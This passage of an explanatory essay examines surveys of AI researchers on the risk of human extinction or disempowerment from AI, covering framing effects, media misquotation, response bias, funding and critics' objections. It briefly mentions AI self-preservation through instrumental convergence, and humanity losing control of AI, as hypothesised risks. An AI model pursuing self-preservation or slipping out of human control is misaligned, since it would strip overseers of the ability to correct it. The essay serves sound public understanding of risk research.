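The tournament's question left out disempowerment, which may be why its AI experts gave 3% when the median on the survey's 100-year question was 5%. The two figures are compatible, given how wide the experts' interval is. Wording can't explain why the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of the AI experts', because both groups answered the same question. Past forecasts can't show whether the superforecasters' better general record matters more here than the AI experts' greater knowledge of the technology, since nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

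### Would example odds change the answers?

The same researchers also found that wording can greatly change such estimates. When they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways, the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, about the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Graduates who saw example odds for other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Someone with no strong view who has to enter a percentage may choose 1 or 5 because these feel small, without considering far smaller numbers.

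This is a serious problem for the 5% figure, because respondents gave their answers as percentages. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but argue that expertise in AI and quantitative training may make them less susceptible. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice thinking about unlikely events, gave higher estimates.

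The argument from training is reasonable but untested. Wording clearly affects AI researchers' answers, since two versions of the HLMI question produced dates 17 years apart. The tournament result is somewhat reassuring, because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and still gave 0.38%, far above one in a million. Showing example odds to a random half of respondents in a future wave would be a much better test.

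One of the tables behind the argument from prior thought seems to contain an error, which weakens the argument. According to that table, 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about those impacts. But another table lists a median of 5% for the first group, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

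The 71% was probably swapped with the 41% listed for extremely good outcomes. If so, the correct comparison is 41% against 34%. The figure for respondents who had thought about the subject a moderate amount would then work out to about 37%, which fits the overall figure of 38%. With the numbers as printed, it would be about 3%.

The difference is clearer on the direct questions about extinction, where the median was 9% among those who had thought more about the risk and 5% among those who had thought less. This doesn't show that thinking about the risk raises people's estimates. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about it a lot because they are already concerned.

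Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found a related pattern, in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many experts accept the concern without knowing one of the main arguments for it. Again, familiarity with these ideas could cause concern, or concern could lead experts to learn about them.

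Other differences between respondents were mostly small. In 2023, the median probability given to extinction was 5% among researchers in both universities and industry. It was 10% among those who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

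## How have the results been used and criticised, and do the criticisms hold?

The survey drew wide attention from its first wave. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 results was the 16th most discussed article of 2017 on Altmetric, which tracks online attention to research. The BBC, *The Economist* and *New Scientist* covered the paper.

Some coverage misreported one forecast, saying that experts had not expected AI to win at Go until the late 2020s. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before the survey went out. The forecast was for AI to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. According to the question's background note, AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life. Respondents were therefore forecasting a machine that could learn from about 2,000 times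 fewer games, so AlphaGo's victory doesn't show whether they were right.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known misquotation was of the 2022 wave. In March 2023, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". The essay said that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. It asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

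The same day, Harris and Raskin's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, released a talk called *The AI Dilemma* (2023) with a simpler version of the claim. The first takeaway listed for the talk is that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI". The talk grew out of slides that the organisation had already shown to heads of institutions in Washington, New York and San Francisco, so the claim may have reached policymakers before the public. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in *Time*.

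Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the figure to the loss-of-control question. Of the 738 people who took the 2022 survey, 162 answered that question, and 81 of them gave a probability of at least 10%. They had all published at one of two conferences but did not necessarily work for leading AI companies. The talk also left out disempowerment and presented the respondents' views as those of AI researchers in general.

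Sundin's correction also contains a mistake. He divides 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted to get a 4% response rate. But only a random subset of respondents saw the question, so the relevant rate is the 17% for the whole survey. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the share of respondents giving at least 10% was probably between 42% and 58%. In the larger 2023 sample, the share was 51%.

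"About half of respondents" was therefore accurate for this question, but this question produced the highest estimates. The presenter Lester Holt summarised the survey better in an NBC interview with Harris and Raskin, transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*. He said nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the answers to the general question, which 559 people answered in 2022.

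The aeroplane comparison is weaker than the number. Sundin likens the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets, since nobody in 2022 knew how to build the AI in question. He has a point, because aircraft engineers can base their estimates on a finished design and test flights. But without a design, there is reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones.

### One survey, opposite headlines

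In January 2024, Semafor covered the 2023 results under the headline *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, and Scientific American covered them under *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Gizmodo reported that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad, which could have supported a positive headline.

Semafor wrote that a majority thought there was a 5% chance of an existential threat. In fact, 58% gave *at least* 5%, and many gave much more. The year before, in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace had warned against the opposite misreading, that a median of 5% means 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe.

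"Wipe out humanity" is also narrower than the survey's questions. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability that respondents gave was for literal extinction, and that extinction may be a small part of it. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and the direct questions included permanent disempowerment.

Comparing individuals' views with the survey requires the same care. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic caused a public row in September 2026 by putting the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. His claim is much stronger than the similar-sounding answer that half of the respondents gave. The survey's shortest time limit for extinction was 100 years, and even that question also counted disempowerment.

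### Do worried researchers answer more often?

In 2023, about 85% of the people the team reached did not respond. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to take part, the survey would overstate how worried researchers in the field are.

Grace replies that the response rate is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and its results suggest about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is true, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased, so her other evidence is more useful.

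The invitation didn't mention risk, but it named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace tried different logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning about AI. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, but says it was not a careful experiment.

Few people can have left the 2023 survey because of its questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

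The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

| Group | How often they took part | How their opinions differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median for extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
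| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely as the average | Almost no difference |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely as the average | Those who studied there expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher risk of extinction |

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American that she suspected the survey attracts junior people, who get fewer emails. The citation figures support her, but senior researchers gave much the same answers, so this can't have changed the results much. She also objected that the team leaves out conferences on AI and ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. The team can't answer this objection by comparing respondents with non-respondents, because it never invited people who publish only at those conferences.

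The larger problem is that the comparison covers careers and demographics, while the suspected bias concerns opinions. To assess opinions, Grace and colleagues rely on how much respondents said they had already thought about what smarter-than-human machines would mean for society. The top answer, "a great deal", was chosen by 10.3%. This is a reasonable upper limit on the share who work on AI safety, but it understates how many respondents already had opinions. Including those who chose "a lot", which the survey illustrates as having thought "enough to have my own views on the topic", brings the total to 1,113 people, or about 40%.

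Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so people with a strong prior interest in AI risk can't be the reason for that figure.

A mild tilt across the whole field is harder to rule out. Suppose that a share p of all researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and that they are r times as likely as the others to take the survey. Their share among respondents would be

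rp / (rp + 1 − p).

In 2023 this share was 58%. If worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be 50%, and any larger difference would put the true median below 5%. Some of the gaps in the table are about this big, so a ratio of 1.4 is plausible. For the true share to be as low as 25%, worried researchers would have to be about four times as likely to respond. Response bias could therefore shift the exact median fairly easily, but it is much less likely to overturn the finding that many researchers see a real risk.

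Some people refuse because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they had not taken part. Two of the 12 who replied said it was partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, but 12 replies are far too few to estimate how common this is. Grace suggests a better test, paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the results change.

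### Who pays, and who chooses the questions?

The published paper names Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, both of which have supported work on existential risk. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes that MIRI is AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor and that Grace has called AI "decently likely to literally destroy humanity". She compares the team to an anti-vaccine campaigner studying vaccine safety.

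Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias while secretly introducing it.

This is a decent answer to the charge of bending results for money, for which the critics offer no direct evidence. It doesn't address the more plausible concern that people who already consider extinction important will choose what to ask and emphasise. If the money is easy to find because certain funders also worry about extinction, that isn't evidence of independence either.

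The team registered the 2023 survey and analysis in advance and published the anonymised data. Weiss-Blatt used the 2022 data to check how many people had answered the extinction questions. She also wrote that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey, but one did in October 2025. These checks make selective reporting unlikely, but they can't make the choice of questions neutral. That would require a separate survey by a team without these ties.

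### Are the answers more than guesses?

Dietterich doubts that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis" and points out that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace largely agrees. She lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions among the survey's main weaknesses, and notes that respondents disagree so much that most of them must be fairly far off.

Surveying more people won't remove a framing effect, because the framing shifts many of their answers in the same direction. Grace and colleagues mention that the average of many noisy predictions is sometimes quite accurate, but this works when people err in different directions and their errors cancel out.

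A related worry is that people might write "5%" to mean "very unlikely". Grace argues that someone who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that if 5% meant almost nothing, it would be unclear what the answers of 10% and 50% meant. This is a good argument against simple rounding, but it leaves open whether showing respondents example odds would change their answers.

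Grace's main defence is that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that regulates AI, or decides not to, is guessing what AI will do, and where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. That justifies asking researchers, but not putting 5% into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measured accident rate. Grace doesn't recommend doing so either. She says the results often warrant urgent, more dedicated analysis, which is close to Dietterich's proposal to fund careful research on each risk.

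### Does asking about extinction create the worry?

Dietterich also says that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some make respondents assume HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

The results don't suggest that these features inflated the estimates. The mean estimate was lowest for the one question that assumes HLMI and highest for the one that names a broad cause.

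Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This makes it harder to argue that the survey primes everyone to think about extinction. Still, a direct question forces people to give a number for something they might never have raised themselves, and an open question can show how many would raise it.

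In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had written AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv. They collected 165,226 names and emailed a random 99,516 of them, with two reminders and no payment. Of those emailed, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) completed it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). The response rate they state is the 7.6% who started. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 18% of those reached opened the survey and 14% finished it.

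In the UCL paper, O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the Expert Survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides the researchers' diversity and uncertainty. A footnote directs readers to Grace's FAQ for a response. There, Grace calls the UCL methods worse in most relevant ways, citing the response rate, the lack of reported steps to reduce non-response bias and an unclear choice of whom to survey. The 2026 paper explains the sampling clearly enough to answer the last complaint. The other two still hold, and O'Donovan and colleagues themselves assume some self-selection.

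They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

These shares depend partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, assigned up to three to each answer, and separated existential risk from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five make up at most 12%. But merging categories would raise the shares of other worries too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. On any reasonable grouping, most respondents named something other than an AI catastrophe.

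*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Ananya Karanam of the UCL team, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because someone can think an event has a real chance of happening and still worry most about something else. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but worried most about misinformation, the Expert Survey would correctly report a median of 5%, and the UCL survey would correctly find that nobody named extinction.

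People can be very concerned about a risk without ranking it first, so a small share in the UCL survey is weak evidence about overall concern. Only 9% of its respondents named misinformation as their greatest worry, but 86% of those asked in the 2023 Expert Survey said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.
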